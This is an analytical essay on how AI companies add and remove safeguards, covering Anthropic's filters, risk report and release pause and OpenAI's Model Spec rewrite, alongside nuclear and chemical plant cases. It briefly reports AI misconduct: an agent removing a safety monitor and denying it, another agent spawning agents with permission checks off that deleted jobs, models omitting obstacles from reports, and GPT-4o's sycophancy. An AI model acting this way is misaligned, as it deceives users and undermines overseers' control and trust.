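The August report describes other safeguards that had stopped working without anyone noticing. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions that nobody had revisited made it start other agents with their permission checks switched off. The company found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

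A team that never reviews old settings can end up with fewer working safeguards than it thinks it has. In a periodic review, the team would look for safeguards to repair as well as safeguards to drop. Reviewers would have found an exemption covering 50,000 people if they had asked who was exempt.

As a further check, Anthropic asked Claude to review a draft of the report. An instance of Mythos 5 was given access to internal messages, documents and code, and spent 24 minutes looking for anything the draft had misrepresented or left out. It judged the draft largely faithful but made three criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

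This sort of self-assessment takes little effort, and in this case it found something. But a Claude model's assessment of Anthropic's account of Claude models is a poor substitute for an outside review, as the assessment acknowledged by disclosing a conflict of interest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an external review of these reports but hasn't asked for one.

### The policy loosens while the filters tighten

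In 2026, Anthropic's filters often didn't follow its policy, which suggests that written commitments weren't the main thing keeping the filters in place.

One threshold in the policy covered models that could "significantly help" people create new kinds of biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic rewrote it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web. In the August report, the company accepts that its models may give such people significant help but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold, though they arguably would have met the old one. Anthropic narrowed this commitment in the same summer that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

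The policy also has no threshold for hacking, as noted on rud.is, yet the cybersecurity filters grew faster than almost anything else. The model's abilities, a government order and the company's own judgement of the danger seem to have driven that growth.

thezvi thinks the new weapons threshold describes a reasonable main scenario but may be too narrow. The larger complaint is that AI companies rewrite a threshold when crossing it would be inconvenient, when the original idea was to agree in advance that if a certain thing happened, the company would respond in a certain way. To mean anything, a commitment has to bind a company even when it thinks the result is silly.

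But thezvi also sees a danger in making rules impossible to relax, because a company that can never loosen a commitment has a good reason never to make a strict one. The bar for changing a rule should still be high, especially when a pending decision depends on it. This seems right to me for filters as well as policies, and it suggests that a company should decide what evidence would justify dropping a filter before anyone wants to drop it.

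Version 3.4 of the policy, which the August report refers to, also lists safeguards Anthropic plans to add before AI can dramatically speed up AI research. They include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic checks of how Claude behaves, and stronger internal red-teaming.

### Pausing releases until the filters improve

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. He explained that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

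Some news reports confused the release pause, which depends on the filters, with a separate decision in the same essay that does not. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment.

The pause is a costly addition to the release rules. When Anthropic faced a similar problem with Fable 5, it chose to launch behind filters that blocked far too much, but this time it held the models back. A company in that position has a strong commercial reason to build more precise filters, since imprecise ones now delay products as well as annoy users.

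Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, although the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its allies. One day's share price is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay, but they would probably have reacted less well to an announcement that Anthropic had switched a filter off.

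Unlike most of the safeguards in this history, the pause came with a condition for ending it. But the condition is vague, because Amodei's statement gives no rate of misses or false blocks that the classifiers have to reach. The TSA, by comparison, had a test that its shoe scanners could fail. If Anthropic resumes releases in the spring, outsiders will need the test results to know whether it did so because the filters improved or because it no longer wanted to wait.

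## OpenAI's responses to incidents and its rewritten Model Spec

OpenAI can remove products quickly. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised even their terrible ideas. Four days after the update, OpenAI withdrew it because of this *sycophancy*, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

On 2 May OpenAI explained what it had missed. During training, a model gets rewards for good answers, and for this update the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the one that limited flattery. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for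 sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

Withdrawing the update was much easier than removing a safeguard usually is. The earlier version still existed, the new one was only a few days old, and anyone with a ChatGPT account could see the problem. In June, OpenAI also rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. That version was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

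After reviewing the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI mostly added checks. It promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch, and to let problems such as deception block a launch even when users liked the model. It also promised to add a testing phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its automated tests, including those for sycophancy.

The live trial, an existing test, failed to expose the flattery because OpenAI had treated users' approval as a sign of quality, when that approval was part of the problem. The company kept such trials and said it would improve them. This seems right, since they can catch other faults and dropping them would not have exposed the flattery either.

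The additions were probably justified, because OpenAI had found a failure that none of its tests measured. According to GPT-5's system card, published that August, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less often among paying users. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to flatter less, so we can't tell how much the new checks contributed.

### After the Raine lawsuit

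On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him during months of conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but it denied responsibility for his death in a later court filing.

Over the following year, the company introduced these measures:

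| Date | Measure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Routing of conversations that show acute distress to slower reasoning models | Addition |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls, including alerts when a teenager seems to be in serious distress | Addition |
| 3 October 2025 | Retraining of GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, which takes over the routed conversations | Replacement |
| 27 October 2025 | New rules on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the AI | Addition |
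| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Addition |
| 20 January 2026 | Start of age prediction, which estimates from an account's activity whether its user is under 18 | Addition |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on how the AI should relate to teenagers | Clarification |

The release notes record OpenAI replacing only one of these measures with another. OpenAI had been sending distressed users to reasoning models, which take longer to answer. After the October retraining, OpenAI said that GPT-5 Instant performed just as well on these conversations, so it sent these users to that model instead. They got help sooner, but the notes give no figures comparing the models' performance.

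OpenAI reported that its automated graders found the retrained model's behaviour acceptable in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. This is a real improvement if the graders are right, but OpenAI wrote the test and set the standard. Because the company chose hard cases, the 9% failure rate doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

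Those figures don't cover the parental controls or age prediction. To judge the controls, outsiders would need to know how many families use them, how many alerts are false alarms, and whether the real ones reach parents in time. To judge age prediction, they would need to know how often it mistakes teenagers for adults and how often it mistakes adults for teenagers. When the system is unsure, OpenAI gives the user the teenage version, which adults can leave by proving their age. OpenAI deliberately accepts false blocks with this default, which is similar to the safety margin on Fable 5's filters.

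The routing, the alerts to parents and the model's own response all depend on software recognising distress in what someone types, so all three could fail in the same conversation if the signs are hard to recognise.

Age prediction may eventually let OpenAI narrow other safeguards. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that it planned to relax the restrictions for adults once it could tell which users were adults. The company had promised some of these changes for December but missed the date.

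*Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) describes growing pressure on companies over how they protect teenagers. Under that pressure, OpenAI would have been unlikely to drop one of the new protections, even if someone there had shown that it was redundant. But OpenAI also had good reason to add protections, because the lawsuit concerned a death and the company had admitted a weakness. The public record doesn't show whether the pressure or these reasons mattered more.

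### How the Model Spec grew

The August clarification and two of the measures in the table are changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The Spec is a safeguard because OpenAI trains its models to follow it and tests them against it.

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024, in *Introducing the Model Spec*. The draft contained objectives, rules and default behaviours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior*. It was about ten pages long, and the February 2025 version was 63. By October 2025 the Spec had reached about 240,000 characters, including its examples, or about 80 pages at 3,000 characters a page.

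These are rough comparisons, and length is a poor measure of how much the Spec restricts a model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the February version was meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request, which implies that the model should answer everything else. That version also embraced "intellectual freedom", under which no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, so long as the model didn't cause significant harm. People asking controversial questions could therefore expect fewer obstacles, even though the Spec had grown sixfold.

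The main public changes after that were:

| Version | Added | Removed, replaced or demoted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Two principles for AI agents; a section barring hidden objectives | Refusals replaced by "safe completions", which help as far as is safe |
| October 2025 | A section on users' real-world relationships; guidance on delusions and mania | None listed |
| December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | None listed |
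| August 2026 | A section on being clear about capabilities and limits | Outdated guidance for older models |
| October 2026 | Guidance on context, oversight, human agency and social norms | Most detailed style guidance; rule on side effects demoted |

The first four updates in the table added at least four sections. The release notes list one outright removal, of "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", which answered without first working through a problem. The notes cover only highlights, so there may also have been smaller cuts.

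OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of a rule that models no longer needed. The Spec had told earlier models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, but by March 2026 newer models had learned to do this in training. If this rule was part of what OpenAI removed in August, the company could drop it because it knew what the rule was for and that it was no longer needed. Managers of the very safe systems that Amalberti described usually didn't know this about an old rule. Removing the rule would also have been easy to defend, since dropping an instruction about calculations was unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

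The process for changing the Spec makes additions likely. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI says updates usually follow public feedback, problems found in testing, policy changes, and new capabilities or products. Any of these could lead OpenAI to cut a rule, but the list doesn't include a regular search for rules that no longer have any effect. OpenAI also said it expected the Spec to "expand and clarify" as models and products changed.

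### The rewrite of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A longer list of instructions would still miss some of those situations.

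The clearest cut in the rewritten Model Spec was to its guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The company kept some stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't take a side to please the user.

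In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that "love humanity" and "be curious" no longer have their own sections, although traces of both remain. The word "kindness" is also gone.

OpenAI also added several pages on how to use context, such as a user's earlier conversations, without revealing private information or overriding what the user has just asked for. The new rules prohibit a model from delegating a forbidden task to another agent. They also require it to support human oversight, including attempts to correct it or shut it down, and to report signs that the oversight has been compromised. The previous week, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). That case shows why OpenAI might want the new text on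 oversight, though the text may not be a response to it.

OpenAI demoted the rule most relevant to this history, which covers side effects. Under this rule, an agent should avoid unnecessary disruption and disclose actions it can't undo. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy a computer desktop probably doesn't want it to delete the files.

The Spec gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a rule at the top level, called root, during a conversation. A user or developer can switch off a user-level rule by saying so explicitly. The rule on side effects moved from root to user level, so in principle a user can now tell an agent not to worry about them.

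This apparent narrowing may change little. Mowshowitz disliked it but reported Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already tell the model to do. OpenAI also added a root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test or simulation.

### A simplification or an exchange?

On the whole, OpenAI replaced some rules with others. It simplified the guidance on style, added guidance on context and oversight that is at least as demanding, and left the firm prohibitions on the worst uses unchanged. Mowshowitz also found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

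In a smaller change, OpenAI merged two of the Spec's three risk categories and split the other, so the total stayed the same. The old categories were misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new ones are manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Mowshowitz would prefer four categories, to keep both distinctions. A reviewer who asked only what was missing could easily end up with four or five categories without anyone asking whether they improve the model's behavior.

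Dropping the style rules could also have drawbacks. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained that a model could in theory work out some answers from general principles, such as whether a programmer wants an explanation or just the code, but that this would be impractical and would make behaviour less predictable. Models have improved since then, and OpenAI may be right that they no longer need as much help. It could check by running the same model with the old and new guidance on a large set of ordinary requests, then measuring how much the answers vary and which ones users prefer.

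I think OpenAI's case for judgement is consistent with its argument in March that intelligence alone can't settle questions of value and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable. The company kept explicit limits where mistakes are dangerous and removed detail mostly where mistakes are annoying. We can therefore learn little from the rewrite about how OpenAI would remove a rule against a serious harm.

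Mowshowitz objects to treating love for humanity as a "style" that could be retired. The label may come from the old Spec, which put the model's default personality under a heading about appropriate style. The objection is still a good one, because OpenAI wants models to use judgement where instructions run out, and a model's attitude towards people should matter most there. Mowshowitz had already warned in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that relying purely on rules would fail as models became more capable, so he is not asking for more rules.

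In OpenAI's favour, the new value of care partly overlaps with the old wording. Under it, the model should attend to the circumstances of the people affected and do work they can rely on. It is much easier to test whether a model noticed a user's deadline than whether it loves humanity. Nobody has shown that a model trained on the old wording treats people better than one trained on the new, so both sides are guessing about the effect of the change.

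OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Spec and reports that its later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. It also reports that some of the improvement over older models came from changes in the Spec itself, which complicates any comparison before and after the rewrite. If the company dropped a style rule that models often broke, compliance would rise without any change in model behavior. Even perfect compliance wouldn't show that a particular rule prevents harm.

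*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent advice exists on writing model specs, so developers have little outside guidance on what to keep in them.

In November 2026, soon after the rewrite, OpenAI found that its new GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, in two tests, to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions. With GPT-5.6, by contrast, OpenAI had trained the model to be cautious so that the company could rely less on added instructions. The Codex instructions seem a sensible fix because OpenAI measured the benefit, and it could remove them if a later model reports obstacles without being told to.

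### Removals that look like retreats

OpenAI has also removed some features that outsiders considered safeguards. In February 2025, the same week it published the expanded Spec, it removed the orange boxes in ChatGPT that warned users their messages might break its rules. Staff said the warnings were often unnecessary or hard to explain. The company said removing them didn't change the model's answers.

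If that is correct, the boxes were close to safety clutter, because they didn't stop the model from answering and they annoyed people who had asked something harmless. But they might have had some other effect, such as making a user reconsider before asking again. OpenAI could have tested this by hiding the boxes from half its users and comparing how often the two groups repeated a flagged request. It may have done so, but it didn't publish a result with the change.

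The timing suggested a less generous explanation, that OpenAI had given in to political pressure. Allies of President Trump, including Elon Musk and David Sacks, had been accusing chatbots of censoring conservative opinions. OpenAI said its new emphasis on intellectual freedom reflected a long-held belief in giving users control. Removing useless warnings during a political argument would look like giving in, and a company that had given in could still say the warnings were useless. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which explanation was right from the removal alone.

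Two months later, on 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for before releasing a model. Persuasion had been one of four categories the framework tracked, and some OpenAI models had already reached "medium" on it, one level below the rating that would have prevented their release. The company said it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

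There was a respectable argument for no longer tracking persuasion. The new framework reserved tracking for severe harms that are plausible, measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion fits those criteria badly, since it usually works slowly and its effects are hard to separate from those of everything else people read. A framework that covers every possible harm may also distract staff from those that could kill thousands of people.

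But neither substitute measures how persuasive the next model is. Restrictions on campaigning set rules for customers, and investigations find some of those who break them. OpenAI released o3 the day after the change, and its system card rated only the three categories still on the list. Outsiders had lost a measurement they could have used to judge whether dropping the category was wise. Anthropic's rewritten weapons threshold raised a similar suspicion, although Anthropic kept weapons in its policy.

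The flattering GPT-4o update came out ten days after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The old persuasion tests probably wouldn't have caught the problem, because they measured things such as whether a model could win an argument or talk another model into giving it money, and a model can flatter someone without trying to change their mind.

Removing a safeguard can look much worse after a death, as the Raine family's lawsuit shows. In an amended complaint in October 2025, the family alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide twice. The 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about suicide. The first Model Spec instead instructed it to let people feel heard and direct them to help. According to the complaint, the February 2025 version then removed suicide from the list of prohibited content and instructed the model to take care in risky situations.

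OpenAI may have been right to end outright refusals. Someone in despair who is refused might not ask anyone else, while a good answer could lead them to a crisis line. OpenAI didn't go back to refusals after the lawsuit, and its October 2025 update told models to acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing dangerous beliefs. The family argues in part that ChatGPT kept talking when it should have stopped, and they can cite the written, dated rule change that ended refusals to support this.

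OpenAI says that public rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. This is good for accountability, but it also lets a lawyer compare the old and new wording. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims, so the people approving a deletion had reason to think about how it might look in court. If they had kept the refusals and a suicidal user had gone away without help, a lawyer would have had no deleted sentence to quote.

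## Safeguards at nuclear and chemical plants

In October 1966, a safety device caused part of the fuel to melt in Fermi 1, an experimental nuclear reactor near Detroit. The reactor's builders had added zirconium plates to a cone-shaped structure below the core in 1959, as a late design change. The plates were meant to limit the damage if the reactor vessel broke or lost all its coolant, according to the nuclear engineer Touran (2022).

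Liquid sodium cooled the reactor by flowing up through bundles of fuel called assemblies. In June and August 1966, workers noticed that the sodium leaving some assemblies was as much as nearly 50% hotter than the sodium leaving others, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. They moved assemblies around but didn't find the cause. On 5 October, radiation alarms went off while the operators were slowly raising the power, and the operators shut the reactor down. A plate had broken off and blocked 97% of the flow to two assemblies, which had partly melted.

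Michigan News Source reports that nobody was hurt and no elevated radiation escaped, but the reactor was out of service for nearly four years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* argues that the design's reviewers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a plate came loose. It compares the plates to the extra lifeboats on the *Eastland*. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, the *Eastland*'s owners added lifeboats, which made the already unstable ship more top-heavy. It capsized in Chicago in 1915.

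The operators restarted Fermi 1 without the plates. The Union of Concerned Scientists takes this as a strong sign that the reactor had never needed them, but a company might also remove a useful part after it caused fuel to melt. Engineers later concluded that a complete loss of coolant flow was impossible, which is better evidence that the plates were unnecessary. If the engineers were right, at least part of the case for the plates was wrong from the start, and nobody acted on the mistake until after a partial meltdown.

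### How extra safeguards backfire

The sociologist Charles Perrow discussed Fermi 1 in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and argued that a safety device, like any other part, can break and can affect other parts in ways nobody planned. The danger is greatest in plants where such surprises are common and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, and adding one more part creates another 100. The parts in most pairs never affect each other. But reviewers who check only that the new part does its own job may miss a pair that does interact, as they did with the plate and the coolant inlets.

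This is a good reason to review additions carefully, but it doesn't show how many safeguards a plant should have. The radiation alarms at Fermi 1 were extra parts too, and they helped the operators stop the accident. The danger a safeguard adds depends on what it can physically do when it fails. A plate in the coolant's path can block the flow, while a broken alarm usually just stays silent or goes off for no reason.

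The political scientist Scott Sagan applied a similar argument to people. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) described three ways extra guards could make the sites less secure.

Adding guards can increase the risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. A guard who secretly works for thieves can open the gate for them, however many honest colleagues are on duty. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would do this. A force of ten then has about a 1% chance of including such a guard, and a force of 50 has about a 5% chance. Guards do sometimes betray the people they protect, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

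People may also shirk. A lone guard who hears a noise has to go and look, but one of five may assume that somebody else will. People who feel well protected may also take bigger risks, such as keeping more dangerous material at a site because it has so many guards, which can cancel out the added protection.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such effects are possible, but not how common they are at real sites. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn suggests further drawbacks, such as guards feeling less valued as team members, and cites interviews suggesting that some US plants had these problems after 2001. Yet Bunn points out that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. Sagan accepts that the argument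 shows only that someone has to think carefully about how many guards to use.

The main reply to Perrow and Sagan is that redundancy works very well when failures are independent. US reactors keep diesel generators in case they lose outside power. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to cope with a complete loss of outside and backup power, 11 of 78 plants had generators that were less than 95% reliable on average. Afterward, only 3 of 102 did, according to the commission's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003). Two generators that are each 95% reliable fail together only one time in 400, if their failures are independent.

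In March 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of the backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Five more in the same basements would have flooded too, but one on a hill might have kept the cooling pumps running. As with the layers of filters described earlier, an extra generator helps most when it doesn't share the weaknesses of the others.

### Bhopal: safeguards that were off

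The Bhopal disaster is the obvious argument against switching off safeguards. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made pesticide in Bhopal from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid. On the evening of 2 December 1984, about 500 litres of water got into an MIC storage tank, according to ARIA (2014), the French government's record of industrial accidents. The water reacted with the MIC and heated it.

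At 11 pm an operator at the Bhopal plant noticed that the pressure in a tank was higher than usual but within its working range, according to HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*. By 12:15 am it was rising rapidly. A safety valve opened and released gas, which drifted over nearby housing and killed thousands of people.

According to *Bhopal gas tragedy* (Kok, Choong and colleagues, 2019), nobody will ever know exactly how the water got in. But the plant had safeguards against contaminated MIC, however the contamination happened. Union Carbide's safety director listed many of them at a press conference the following March, and *Rethinking Bhopal* reproduces the list. The table shows the state of the main safeguards that night.

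| Safeguard | What it could have done | State on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Kept the MIC at about 0°C and slowed the reaction | Off; the tank was at 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warned staff when the tank passed 11°C | No use, since the tank was already warmer |
| Spare tank | Taken some of the contaminated MIC | Not used |
| Scrubber | Neutralised at least some of the gas with caustic soda | On standby since 23 October |
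| Flare tower | Burned the gas that the scrubber missed | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water curtain | Absorbed some of the escaping gas | Jets didn't reach high enough |

The temperatures and the scrubber's date come from the company's own investigation, which campaigners quote in *UCC’s Report*.

These safeguards were off for different reasons. Staff had taken the flare tower out of service for repairs and put the scrubber on standby after the plant stopped making MIC. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports that the refrigeration had been diverted to another part of the plant. *The Crime of Union Carbide*, on a campaign website, alleges that a manager shut it off in June 1984 to save money.

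The Bhopal plant was short of money. Its pesticide cost four times as much to make there as in the United States, according to JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine. The company had decided to close the plant and was using up its last batch of methyl isocyanate (MIC). This makes the allegation that safeguards were off to save money plausible, but it doesn't prove why any one of them was off.

It is hard to say how many lives the missing safeguards would have saved. Refrigeration would have given the operators much more time to act, though it couldn't have kept the water out. The scrubber alone might not have handled so much gas, and the flare tower was meant to destroy what got past it. Both were out of action, so the gas escaped untreated.

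Each of these decisions may have looked reasonable on its own, but the managers should have checked whether the hazard was gone. Bhopal still had about 83 tonnes of MIC in its tanks after production stopped, even though the halt in production could make the scrubber seem unnecessary.

The shutdowns also made one another more dangerous. Turning off the refrigeration disabled the alarm, because the tank then stayed above the alarm's threshold. Repairing the flare tower would have been much less dangerous with the scrubber running. Someone needed to track which safeguards were out of service at the same time and prevent another shutdown when too few remained.

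Bhopal shows the danger of removing safeguards piecemeal while the hazard remains. It doesn't show what would have happened if the company had reviewed them together and dropped one that duplicated another. The plant's situation was closer to Anthropic's during the eleven months when Anthropic's contractors' filters were off, because in both cases some of the listed safeguards weren't working.

### What you don't have can't leak

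Six years before Bhopal, the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz suggested in his paper *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* that engineers should first ask whether they need a hazard at all. Engineers usually accept the hazard and then add equipment to control it.

The Bhopal plant made MIC as an intermediate in one unit and turned it into pesticide in another. According to JPT, the design was supposed to keep the amount of stored MIC to a minimum. If the plant had used MIC as fast as it made it, a leak might have released kilograms instead of tonnes. A way of making the pesticide without MIC would have been better still.

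*Inherently safer design* means removing or reducing a hazard so that the plant needs fewer safeguards against it. Engineers can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a less dangerous one, use it at a lower temperature or pressure, or simplify the plant to make it harder to operate wrongly. An AI company does something similar when it leaves dangerous material out of a model's training data.

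Safeguards are much easier to remove once the hazard is gone. The managers at Bhopal switched off the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare tower while the plant still held MIC. If they had used up or destroyed the MIC first, they could have switched off all three the next day without endangering anyone.

Inherently safer design has limits. A factory that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, which moves some of the danger from the tank to the road. A milder substitute may have problems that take years to discover. And some hazards are essential to what a plant does, such as the fuel in a nuclear power station.

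### What hydrogen recombiners did

Nuclear plants need safeguards, but they may not need all the ones they have. In 2003 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission removed one and published its reasons.

The fuel in most reactors sits in zirconium tubes. If the reactor loses its cooling water, the hot zirconium reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can burn or explode. A hydrogen recombiner combines the hydrogen with oxygen to make water. This protects the containment, the strong structure around the reactor that keeps radioactive material in.

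In 1978 the commission introduced a rule, 10 CFR 50.44, on controlling hydrogen in containments. It required plants to be ready for an accident in which up to 5% of the cladding reacted. The following year about 45% reacted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the hydrogen exploded without seriously damaging the containment.

The commission then added requirements, as organisations usually do after an accident. In 1981 it required some types of plant to fill their containments with nitrogen (*inerting*), so that hydrogen would have too little oxygen to burn. It also required recombiners at many plants. In 1985 it required other types to control much larger amounts of hydrogen, which they did with igniters that burn it before it builds up.

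After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required more plants to have hydrogen recombiners. But the recombiners were still designed for the small accident assumed in the 1978 rule, and they couldn't have handled the amount of hydrogen produced at Three Mile Island.

### What the risk analysis found

During the 1980s and 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for research on severe accidents. The research found that hydrogen from the small accident couldn't break a containment early on, and that the recombiners made little or no difference in the large accidents that could. The commission's *Regulatory Analysis for 50.44* explains that recombiners are ineffective for the first 24 hours after the core starts to melt, because either there is far too much hydrogen for them or the containment is already inert.

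In 2001, France's nuclear regulator ordered hydrogen recombiners that could handle severe accidents, and each plant needed about 40. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that large American containments could survive the hydrogen without them. It attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about how much hydrogen would build up, when it would ignite, and how well a containment has to perform.

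The old recombiners did have one possible use, at 30 reactors with small Mark I and Mark II containments. Radiation slowly splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, so after several days even an inert containment could hold an explosive mixture. The analysts estimated the effect of removing the recombiners from one of these reactors over its remaining 35 years.

| Effect of removal, per reactor | Value in 2002 dollars |
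|---|---|
| More harm to public health from accidents | −21,300 |
| More damage to property outside the plant | −1,300 |
| Less radiation for maintenance workers | +23,000 |
| Lower running costs | +470,000 |
| Paperwork and equipment changes | −32,500 |
| Net benefit | about +438,000 |

The commission calculated the first figure from the extra radiation dose the public would receive without recombiners, an average of 0.82 person-rem a year. This unit adds up the doses of everyone within 50 miles. The commission valued each person-rem at $2,000 and multiplied the yearly cost by about 13, because $1 a year for 35 years is worth about $13 today at a 7% discount rate.

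On these figures, removal slightly improved safety, because workers would no longer be exposed to radiation while maintaining the recombiners. I wouldn't put much weight on that benefit, because the analysts assumed that a quarter of the maintenance and inspection cost paid for time spent near the equipment. But even without it, removal would have caused an estimated $22,600 of harm to health and property and saved $437,500, so the estimate of harm would have to be about 20 times too low to change the decision.

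The analysts' assumption that the recombiners would work perfectly in an accident also favoured keeping them. But the accidents they counted from causes outside the reactor's own systems were mainly fires. A flood that disabled several safeguards at once would have been a more serious test, as Fukushima later showed.

Removing the recombiners could also help operators during an accident, though the analysts couldn't measure this benefit. Operators had to start and watch the recombiners when they had more urgent things to do, and the commission's staff agreed that this could distract them. Some plants had found a similar problem in simulator training, where a rule about starting the hydrogen monitors within 30 minutes took operators away from more important tasks.

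### Who proposed removal and who could object

In 1998 the commission exempted one plant, San Onofre in California, from the hydrogen requirements as part of a pilot programme. The next year Bob Christie of Performance Technology, a Tennessee company, petitioned the commission to change the rule for all plants, arguing that parts of it made them more dangerous.

Anyone could comment on the petition and later on the proposed rule, which drew 14 letters. The independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the final draft, and its chairman, Bonaca, recommended approval. All the commissioners voted for it in August 2003, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (2003). The process took almost four years.

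A citizens' group objected that the change would benefit only the companies' finances and that the commission had too little evidence from Three Mile Island. The commission estimated that the companies saved a total of about $46 million on the recombiners. But it could also cite two decades of research since the accident, and the group offered no evidence that the recombiners would help in a severe accident.

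Another commenter thought removal would weaken defence in depth. The commission replied that the principle doesn't require a plant to keep every piece of equipment forever, and that other layers can provide enough protection. The reply is right, as long as somebody has checked that the other layers work.

The commission planned to let plants use ordinary commercial hydrogen monitors. A company that sold monitors warned that radiation and airborne particles could make the commercial ones fail in a severe accident. The company had an obvious interest in selling the more expensive kind, but its point was good. The commission allowed commercial monitors but required them to work under those conditions.

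The commission granted only part of Christie's petition. It refused to drop the monitors, because operators use them to judge how badly the core is damaged and whether to vent gas. It also kept the inerting, the igniters, and the requirement to stop hydrogen from collecting in pockets. It kept a much stricter standard for new reactors, which must be able to handle the hydrogen from all the cladding around the fuel.

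The review also found that one safeguard, the igniters, needed strengthening. They ran on mains power, so they wouldn't work in a blackout, when a plant might need them most. The commission took up that problem in a separate study, and by 2007 the affected plants had agreed to provide backup power. The staff might have missed the problem if they had looked only for things to cut from the rule.

The recombiners were easier to remove than most safeguards at AI companies would be, because each reactor's owner paid about $36,000 a year for them and knew what the money was for. Nobody petitions on behalf of the people a redundant AI filter blocks.

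### The explosions at Fukushima

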